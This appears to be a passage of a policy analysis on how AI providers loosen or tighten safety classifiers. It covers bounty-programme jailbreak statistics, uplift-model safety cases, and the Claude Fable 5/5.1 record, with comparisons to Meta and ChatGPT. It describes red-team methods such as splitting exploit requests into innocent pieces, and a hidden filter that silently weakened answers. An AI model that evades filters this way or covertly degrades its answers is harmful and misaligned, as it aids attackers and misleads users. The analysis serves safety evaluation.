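Participants looked for a single technique that would get a guarded model to answer a set of eight harmful questions. An automatic grader compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have given, and counted it as a success if it contained at least half as much of the important detail. A technique that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Rewards reached $35,000 and increased with the number of questions answered and, in later rounds, with how detailed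 the answers were.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Techniques that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

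Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. This is much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts can give, because the participants had a financial incentive and could adapt their attacks.

The ranking of the systems is less certain. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the last system would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities, but they produced one. If the two systems were equally easy to break and the discoveries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the last one would happen about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between the second and third tests, and the systems guarded different models.

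The zero in the third row needs even more caution. Expert attackers outside the reward programme later broke that system with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. So the 569,000 attempts showed only that the programme's participants hadn't found a universal jailbreak.

To compare an old and a new filter fairly, a provider should use the same questions, rewards and model for both, and randomly choose which filter each attacker tests first. If every attacker starts with the old filter, what they learn from it will make the new one look weaker. The provider should also record the time to a first success as well as the number of successes, because a recalibrated filter might show no new vulnerabilities in the test but take half as much work to get past.

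Cunningham and colleagues advise against relying on synthetic tests alone, because developers may improve the filter only on a limited set of cases. They also found that ordinary software bugs around a classifier can have the same effect as a jailbreak. The attackers should therefore test the complete system that users will encounter, not just the retrained part.

Independent testers provide a further check. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private test items to estimate the chance that an attack breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. For chemical weapons, it gives 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones and resistance to common jailbreaks in one index. Such an index can rise when a filter blocks fewer harmless requests,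 even if it also misses more harmful ones, so its components matter more than the total. Providers can also change a filter without releasing a new model, and earlier outside results may then no longer apply.

Government testers can sometimes compare the old and new versions of a filter. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards before and after the company tightened them in June 2026, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also reported that the new classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That shows the fix worked on a known technique, but not how well it would work on variations.

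### From attack results to a safety case

A safety case is meant to show whether protection is sufficient, for example whether a filter that took experts 30 hours to break is strong enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a UK defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument can rest on the model's inability to do anything dangerous, but has to rest on the safeguards once the model has dangerous capabilities.

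Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the AI Security Institute, describe how the developer of a hypothetical AI assistant could test its safeguards. The developer measures how the number of harmful requests each red-team member gets answered changes with the time they spend evading the safeguards. It separately estimates how long it takes to get round an account ban and adds that time to the results. The red-team members should be more capable than the novices they stand in for, be paid well for success, and have no stake in the company.

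An "uplift model" then converts these times into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm each year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long would-be attackers are willing to work. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

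In the model, safeguards make each stage of the work take longer. If an attacker needs r answers and could get Q a day from an unguarded AI system, the work takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r), where E(r) is the time spent evading them. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers at 5 a day, and evasion takes 40 days. The attacker needs 60 days instead of 20. If a recalibration cuts the evasion time to 10 days, the total falls to 30. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 60, five times as many now persist long enough to finish. Counting time over the whole project also captures small gains that add up, which scoring each answer separately can miss.

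The numbers are very uncertain, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack or when they would give up, and the model assumes that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. Developers can choose pessimistic values, but overly pessimistic ones would produce constant false alarms. The approach also works badly when an attacker can do great harm with a few answers. In recalibration, it may be most dependable for comparing the old and new filters, since a provider can hold the uncertain values fixed and change only the measured evasion times.

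One premise of the example safety case is that the safeguards will remain in place or improve. If a provider loosens a filter, that premise no longer holds, and the provider has to repeat the attack tests and the calculation before relying on the argument again.

### Releasing in stages

A provider can run a new filter in the background on real traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month to measure how often their final system would refuse requests. Experts can also help check whether protection has survived by reading the requests that the old filter blocked and the new one would have allowed.

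In the earlier example, about 3,300 of every million requests would fall into this group. If experts read a random 1,000 of them and found nothing harmful, the group could still contain about eight harmful requests. Under that example's assumptions, even one extra miss would outweigh the benefit of the change. Reading all 3,300 would remove the sampling error, but experts still couldn't judge every dual-use request from its text.

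Background testing can't show how attackers will respond to the new filter, because they still face the old one. To find out, the provider has to release the new filter, first to a small share of users. This will quickly show whether complaints fall, but it provides little evidence about misuse. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and 1% of users have the new filter, only about one harmful request will reach it for every million requests made across all users. A first week with no sign of misuse is therefore weak evidence that protection has survived, and a provider that widens access on that basis is relying almost entirely on its earlier tests.

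### Watching for misuse

After release, many more people can look for weaknesses, and those who find one may share it. In an example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer therefore keeps its red team working for months. The team searches social media and black markets as attackers would, and the developer buys a jailbreak when its price falls to what a novice might pay. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as a continuous signal of risk. If jailbreaks became cheaper to buy or quicker to find after a filter was recalibrated, that would be a warning before anyone reported harm.

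Providers also depend on outsiders to report what they find. Anthropic has opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers often give researchers no clear way to reach the right team, and its authors had to use personal contacts. It contrasts Anthropic's open cyber channel with its restricted programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Where reporting is difficult, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a filter still works.

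### Deciding when to reverse the change

Before a provider releases the new filter, it should write down what would make it restore the old one. After the release, users will be used to fewer refusals, and the provider will find it easier to explain away a bad result. Clymer and colleagues give the nearest published model for such a rule. In their model, a developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below a fixed threshold. The developer must then improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access before the estimate exceeds that threshold.

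They allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices need time to complete an attack. A month is soon enough in that case but far too long for a harm that takes days. For the most severe cyber jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

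Neither rule is specific to a loosened filter, for which the provider also has to find out whether the old version would have done better. It can do so by replaying each newly discovered attack against both. A workable set of criteria might look like this:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A high or critical jailbreak beats the new filter but not the old one | Restore the old filter at once and investigate afterwards |
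| A high or critical jailbreak beats both filters | Restrict the topic or access to the model, since restoring the old filter won't help |
| Experts find more harmful requests among the newly allowed ones than the limit permits | Restore the old filter in that field only |
| Attackers need much less time than they did with the old filter | Stop widening the release and repeat the risk estimate |

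The provider can reverse the change only if it has kept the old filter in working order. If it retrained the model, the saved copy may lack other improvements made since. Reversal also can't take back answers that users already have, so where a single answer could cause a catastrophe, the provider has to justify loosening the filter with tests done before release.

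## The record of one deployed system: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Claude Fable 5 has an unusually full public record of how a provider changed its safety filters while people were using the model. In the twelve weeks after launching it on 9 June 2026, Anthropic changed the filters four times, loosening some and tightening others. By September, the filters were interrupting harmless users less often. The evidence that they still protected against serious harm is fairly good for cybersecurity, where outsiders attacked the filters both at launch and after the changes. There is little such evidence for biology, where Anthropic says misuse could be catastrophic.

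### The launch

Anthropic released the same model under two names. Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had some filters removed and went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI model development, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers).

On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research that the selection didn't cover, and because models had become better at real scientific work. Without being trained for the task, models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models in a test of predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That virus is used to deliver gene therapies,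 but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports a trial in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was very small and the task was defensive, but the result helps explain why the filter is broad. If a model can provide a scarce specialist's expertise, the questions worth blocking may look like ordinary research.

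To release Fable 5 quickly, Anthropic accepted filters that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered it "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model available. The filters could be that broad and still affect few sessions because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

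The published evidence of protection mainly concerned hacking. An external reward programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner sent harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, even though the filters had very wide margins.

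### A filter that users couldn't see

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the original system card described a classifier for frontier AI development requests, for which the model would "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. Users who triggered the other classifiers knew that a weaker model had answered.

Anthropic used the filter because it thought Fable 5 might speed up other developers who were building powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though it wrote that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The filter targeted work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models, and Anthropic expected it not to affect most AI research.

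After two days of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice. In an explanation that Willison reproduces, the company said that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden filter can be aimed more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

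This argument has some merit, because an attacker can learn from every visible block which wording failed, and a provider may need a wider safety margin to compensate. By Anthropic's reasoning, making the filter visible probably increased false positives, but the company published no figures for either version.

Hiding a filter also makes its mistakes almost impossible for outsiders to find. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may assume it is the best the model can do and build on it. Someone running a benchmark would record the weakened answer as a lack of ability. Neither would report a false positive, so users could never have checked Anthropic's claim that there were few false positives.

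Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Making the refusals visible doesn't address that objection. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, so the filter serves the company's commercial interest as well as its stated safety aim. The harm it is meant to prevent is indirect, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which blocks are mistakes.

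### The bypass and the suspension

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's filters. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed nothing beyond routine defensive work. If so, the margin worked as designed, because the first publicised breach exposed little of value to an attacker. But the margin also helped to create the incident, since there would have been nothing to bypass if the filters had allowed routine searches for known types of flaw. When a normally blocked request gets through, an observer can't easily tell whether it was dangerous or only fell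 within the safety margin.

Anthropic then tightened the filters with a new classifier. The company said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It did not say how many more false positives there were in routine coding, so nobody outside the company could judge how much the classifier hindered ordinary programmers.

When the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block, which outsiders could use to judge whether a block was a mistake. For example, blocking a defender who was analyzing malware to see how it works was a false positive. The list also covered searches for software flaws, where Anthropic wanted to allow those that other widely available models could do equally well and block those that only Fable 5 could do.

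That policy measures harm against what attackers already have, but it would be hard for a classifier to apply. The text of a request to inspect some code doesn't show whether the code contains a flaw that only Fable 5 would find. Two months later, Anthropic adopted a simpler policy.

### The new biology rules

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one trained on rewritten rules, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. That figure includes correct fallbacks, so it doesn't measure the change in false positives. Some of the drop could come from the new classifier missing harmful requests.

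In September, Anthropic described the improvement differently, saying that the new filters fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two statements sound alike, but they have different implications for protection. Suppose that 1,000 requests triggered fallback before the update, 900 of them benign questions of this kind and 100 dual-use or harmful:

| What happened to the 1,000 fallbacks (hypothetical) | Benign | Dual-use or harmful | Total | Drop in total |
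|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | |
| Benign fallbacks fall by 85%, the rest stay | 135 | 100 | 235 | 76.5% |
| Total falls by 85%, dual-use and harmful stay | 50 | 100 | 150 | 85% |
| Benign fallbacks and total both fall by 85% | 135 | 15 | 150 | 85% |

In the last row, the filter no longer catches most of the requests it should. Both of Anthropic's figures could still be roughly right for innocent reasons. The launch filter blocked almost the whole field, so nearly all the original fallbacks may have been on elementary questions, or the two figures may come from different samples. Separate counts for benign, dual-use and harmful requests would settle the question.

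There are other reasons to think the August change was fairly safe. Fable 5 still handed off requests on the topics closest to weapons work, such as virology, and Anthropic kept a safety margin and consulted experts on the new rules.

However, expert comments on the rules don't test the classifier trained on them. The new rules let Fable 5 give clinicians more help, so an attacker has a reason to present a question about a pathogen as one about patient care. Anthropic's announcement gives no results from testing the retrained classifier against this or any other disguise.

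The model that answers blocked biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August. A better substitute is more useful to scientists who are wrongly blocked, but also to people the filter was right to block. Anthropic says Opus 5 is weaker than Fable 5 in biology, but testers measuring how much protection the system provides must also examine the substitute's answers.

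### The cybersecurity filters in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, which had new cybersecurity filters, replaced Fable 5 as Anthropic's leading public model on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that a release now had to address customers' concerns as well as offer greater intelligence.

Anthropic again described its main figure, a drop of about 60%, in two ways. Its announcement refers in one place to 60% fewer false positives, and in another says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks. If 20 of every 100 interventions were correct and the new filter kept them all, a 60% fall in the total would mean that false positives fell from 80 to 20, or by 75%. If the new filter missed some of the 20 correct blocks, false positives would have fallen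 by less than 75%, and protection would have weakened.

The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which by then included the stricter classifier from June. Part of the September improvement may therefore have been a reversal of June's tightening. For example, if that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, which is only 40% below the launch level.

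Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a more direct measure of false positives. The company sampled cybersecurity conversations with two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and ran the filters on them. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer of these conversations than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. The test separates harmless requests from the rest, but it depends on one model's judgement of what counts as defensive, and it leaves out people who had stopped bringing security work to Claude because of earlier blocks.

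Some of the improvement came from the new rule on searching for flaws. It lets Fable 5.1 look for them in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't. A classifier can apply this rule much more easily than the July policy because the request usually shows which kind of code the user has supplied.

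Anthropic's capability tests support drawing the line between finding flaws and writing exploits. In one test, models searched open-source software for flaws and tried to turn them into attacks. The unfiltered model found at least one flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which already let users search source code for flaws. Allowing the same searches on Fable 5.1 therefore seems to give attackers little extra help. The models differed greatly in turning flaws into attacks. The unfiltered model took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so in four trials. Fable 5.1's filters continued to block exploit writing.

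The test included only parts of the software already known to have flaws, so it may not show which model is better at finding the rarest and best-hidden ones. Those were the flaws Anthropic had wanted to keep Fable 5 from finding in July.

### Attacks on the new filters

The September system card contains the best public evidence that a Fable recalibration preserved protection. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on a set of requests from the categories that the filters should block. That rules out a large loss of protection, but a perfect score can't show how close the classifiers came to failing. The requests were also collected beforehand, so nobody was adapting them to the new boundary.

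A second test did include an adapting attacker. An AI system with no safety training played a human red-teamer and could call the protected model up to 400 times per task. It saw when the filters blocked it and could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The tasks included encrypting a victim's files for ransom and smuggling out stolen data, and an automatic check determined whether the attacker had succeeded. Anthropic ran the same tasks against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found them comparably robust. This is close to the paired comparison a recalibration needs, although the underlying model changed along with the filters.

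Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws using what the new rules allowed. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which the rules permit. In the other ten, the testers split the work into innocent-looking pieces, such as fixes, tests for the fixes and explanations of a type of flaw. Four of those ten led to a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model, which in most cases assembled the attack from Fable 5.1's material.

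Anthropic's defence is that the second model supplied the critical steps every time and that weaker models could probably produce comparable results unaided. The second point is an expectation, which Anthropic could test by giving the weaker model the same tasks without Fable 5.1's contributions. Any drop in its success rate would show how much help the filters had let through. The ten sessions also show a limit of any filter that judges one exchange at a time. Each piece was acceptable under the rules, so a more accurate classifier would have allowed it too.

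Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded on none of the harmful ones and two of the dual-use ones. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

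Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the top level on its severity scale. This does not rule out jailbreaks at the level below, which would still be serious.

An equally robust filter also gives less protection when the model behind it is more capable. The unfiltered June model exploited known flaws in the Firefox browser in 221 of 250 trials, and the unfiltered September model did so in 245. Anyone who gets past the filters now has access to a model that is better at attacks, so the same miss rate allows more harm. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for this reason.

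### Changes in the other layers

Anthropic also changed its data retention policy in September. Businesses disliked the 30-day retention of their traffic that Anthropic had required from launch. Anthropic has since developed a replacement that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, where by default the customer does any human review. Until the replacement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any retention.

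During that interval, Anthropic is less able to detect a slow attack by one of these customers. Trajectory Labs' attacks consisted of requests that were innocent on their own, and a later review of many conversations is more likely to catch such attacks than a classifier is. The added risk is probably small if the eligible customers are established companies, but a stolen account at one of them would be more useful to an attacker than before.

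The model's own refusals had changed too. Anthropic tested them with the classifiers switched off, using clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages:

| Model's own behaviour | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely, no added instructions | 96.94% | 94.67% |
| Harmful requests handled safely, with Claude.ai's instructions | 99.54% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused, no added instructions | 0.01% | 0% |
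| Harmless requests refused, with Claude.ai's instructions | 0.59% | 0.34% |

The model refused plainly harmless requests like these so rarely that retraining could hardly reduce those refusals further. Almost all the overblocking that Fable users complained about must have come from the classifiers. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds on its chat site, the share of harmful requests that the model handled unsafely rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%.

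Anthropic grades these answers strictly and attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. The model refused explicit requests but then gave related practical detail, often while discouraging drug use. That failure is mild, but in longer conversations without the site's added instructions, Fable 5.1 also did worse than its predecessor on biological weapons. Anthropic says that those instructions and the production filters reduce the problem. Protection in biology would then depend more on the classifiers, which Anthropic had just loosened there, and this is a good reason to test the combined system on harmful biology requests.

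### What the filters cost on ordinary tasks

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different filters, the gap between their scores shows how much the filters cost on tasks that nobody intended as attacks. The June figures come from the *System Card* for Fable 5, except for those on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Anthropic published with Fable 5.1:

| Benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
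|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, June models | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, June models | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, June models | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, June models | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, September models | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The two SWE-bench tests consist of ordinary software repairs, and the filters had almost no effect on their scores. Terminal-Bench has a model work through a computer's command line. Version 4.0 includes engineering and scientific problems, some in computational biology, which the filters are more likely to flag.

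Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the June system card, reports that the filters interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on the older Terminal-Bench, with Opus 4.8 taking over partway through the task. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower with the filters than without them. If the two versions did equally well in the uninterrupted trials, success in the interrupted ones was about 18 points lower than it would have been without the filters. That supports Anthropic's claim that fallback is much better than refusal, since a refusal would have lost all of those trials. The 20.9% rate also shows that the launch figure of under 5% of sessions is a poor guide to demanding technical work.

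The September gap of 5.1 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 10 points if all the trials are treated as independent. Still, Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test, so the filters seem to have removed more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over it. Customers paying for Fable 5.1 may therefore get less than half of that improvement on similar work.

The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 didn't shrink between June and September, although Anthropic had made its filters more precise. The measurement is too imprecise to show whether the gap grew. This is consistent with the 60% figure, because that figure concerns cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code, while the benchmark contains many scientific tasks. A large drop in interruptions for the average programmer evidently doesn't guarantee a similar gain on specialised work.

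Filters can also distort comparisons between models. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Anthropic gave both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 zero for every task that the filters interrupted. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, it gave Fable 5 zero for such tasks but let a substitute model finish them for Fable 5.1. The AutomationBench score rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1, but some of that increase may come from the different treatment of blocked tasks rather than from greater ability.

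### Who measured the protection

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which chose the tests, graded many of the answers and loses customers when its filters are too strict. But it has a reason to avoid loose filters too, because the June suspension showed that it could lose access to its whole market for nearly three weeks over a bypass it considered trivial. Anthropic has also published unfavourable results, including the UK institute's progress towards a jailbreak and the decline in Fable 5.1's own refusals.

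Outsiders examined more of the cybersecurity record than the biology record. US government researchers tested the cybersecurity filters before and after the June change, and three outside companies attacked the September version. Anthropic commissioned this work and published the results, although at least Gray Swan designed its own tasks. For the August biology update, the public has the drop in fallbacks, a description of how Anthropic rewrote the rules, and Anthropic's assurance that the classifier still generally works.

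Anthropic may have good evidence that it hasn't released. Publishing which kinds of harmful biology requests get through, and how often, would help attackers choose where to concentrate. But the company could give an independent biosecurity group both versions of the classifier to test on harmful requests that Anthropic has never seen. The group could publish only whether the loss of protection stayed within a limit set in advance. Outsiders could also repeat the biomedical benchmarks on which Fable 5 refused many questions in July. That would show whether the August update helped students and doctors as much as Anthropic says, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

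## What happened when other deployed filters were loosened or tightened

Other companies have changed filters that millions of people were using, and some published figures afterwards. This evidence has much the same weaknesses as the record of Claude Fable 5, because the companies counted wrongful blocks more carefully than harm and changed other things at the same time. Meta's record is the most informative because Meta regularly estimates how much harmful content its filters miss.

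### Web filters at three settings

The cleanest comparison is more than 20 years old. In 2002 the Kaiser Family Foundation, a US health policy organisation, studied software that schools and libraries used to block pornography. Its researchers ran the kinds of searches teenagers might make, sorted the results, and checked which pages seven products blocked at different settings. The average results were:

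| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The strictest setting blocked 17 times as many health pages as the loosest one, but only 4 percentage points more pornography. If students tried to open 100 health pages for every pornographic one, moving from the moderate to the strictest setting would block about 1,900 more health pages for each additional pornographic page it blocked.

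Even the loosest setting blocked about a tenth of the health pages for some searches related to sex, such as those about condoms. As with AI filters, the error rate was low on average but much higher on the subjects closest to the prohibited one.

The researchers could attribute these differences to the settings because they tested the same pages each time. They measured only what the software blocked, not how either kind of mistake affected students.

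### Meta removes fewer posts

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would moderate posts on Facebook and Instagram less aggressively. Its filters remove users' posts rather than block a model's answers, but they also rely on classifiers and thresholds, and they too block some harmless content and miss some harmful content.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, when the company was removing millions of items a day. Meta then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and used extra signals to make some classifiers more accurate. It kept searching for illegal and highly dangerous content but relied more on user reports to find less serious violations.

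By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. But a filter that removes less content will make fewer wrongful removals even if it is no more accurate. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as half. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, argued that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations.

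Precision, the share of removals that are correct, helps separate the two explanations. Meta's December estimate implies precision was between 80% and 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures: just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

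If precision rose from 85% to 90%, the share of removals that were wrong fell by only a third, from 15% to 10%. For mistakes to drop by 75%, total removals would also have had to fall by more than 60%. This calculation is rough because it combines worldwide precision with a US count of mistakes, but it suggests that SMEX was largely right and that Meta reduced its mistakes mainly by removing less.

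### How much harmful content users saw

Removing less content does little damage if users don't see much more harmful content as a result. Meta checks this by estimating prevalence, the share of all content views that go to posts that break its rules. It bases the estimate on labelled samples of content. Its filters don't choose the samples, so the estimate includes violations the filters missed.

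Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories after the change. This is fairly good evidence that the looser filters had little effect on those categories, at least by Meta's definition of a violation. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content increased much more:

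| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how samples were labelled |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
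| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The last figure is about three times the first, but the looser filters can't be blamed for the whole rise. Meta also changed how reviewers label samples, so figures from before and after that change aren't comparable.

Meta's own account links two other changes in prevalence to changes in its filters. In the second quarter of 2025, the company attributed a rise in violent content directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and it took steps to limit the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) then describes a fall in prevalence at the end of the year, after the company adjusted its automated detection. Meta's explanation for the rise is credible because it counts against the company's claim of success.

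Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused Meta of presenting the first results as a victory despite these increases. Social Media Today argued that Meta's systems could have detected and removed much of the extra harmful content, but the company chose to let it through. That fairly describes the effect of raising a threshold, though prevalence doesn't measure how much harm the extra posts did.

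Meta also rewrote its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, so users may have seen more of the content the old rules prohibited even if measured prevalence stayed stable. Meta would have to label one sample under both sets of rules to find out, as with a rewritten classifier constitution.

A quarterly average can also hide harm that happens within days. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* describes three Facebook posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the British riots of summer 2024. The Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, found that Meta had left the posts up and had been too slow to introduce its crisis measures. The riots came before Meta loosened its filters, so they aren't evidence against that decision. But a few posts like these would barely change a quarterly average, even if they helped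 to start an attack.

The Board also criticised the January changes. It said Meta had announced them "hastily" and published nothing about any prior human rights assessment. It asked the company to examine whether less automated detection would do more damage in countries at war or in crisis. This matters because Meta's reported 75% drop in mistakes covers only the United States, while 95% of its users live elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* also criticised the Board for welcoming parts of the new approach before analysing it thoroughly.

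An AI provider could sample answered requests in the same way, but the method works only for fairly common harms. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a sample of 100,000 views contains about 70 violations. If a filter misses 5 harmful requests per million, as in the earlier example, a sample of 100,000 requests has about a 40% chance of containing even one.

### ChatGPT and conversations about suicide

If a chatbot refuses to answer someone who tells it about suicidal thoughts, it can leave that person without help. Continuing the conversation can also do harm if the model goes along with the person's thinking. The dispute over ChatGPT is about how OpenAI balanced these risks and when it changed the balance.

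The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In an amended complaint in October, they alleged that the company had loosened its rules twice before his death. They allege that ChatGPT had to refuse to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI instructed it to continue such conversations, and that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content. OpenAI has denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

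OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and then tightened them. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He wrote that OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

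Two weeks later, OpenAI published test results for an updated version of GPT-5. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new version's answers met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that the share of answers in real traffic that fell short of them had dropped by 65%.

These figures support Altman's claim that the model had improved, but they don't measure the effect of the relaxation he announced. They also measure how well answers followed guidelines that OpenAI had developed with clinicians, not what happened to the people who received them. Clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

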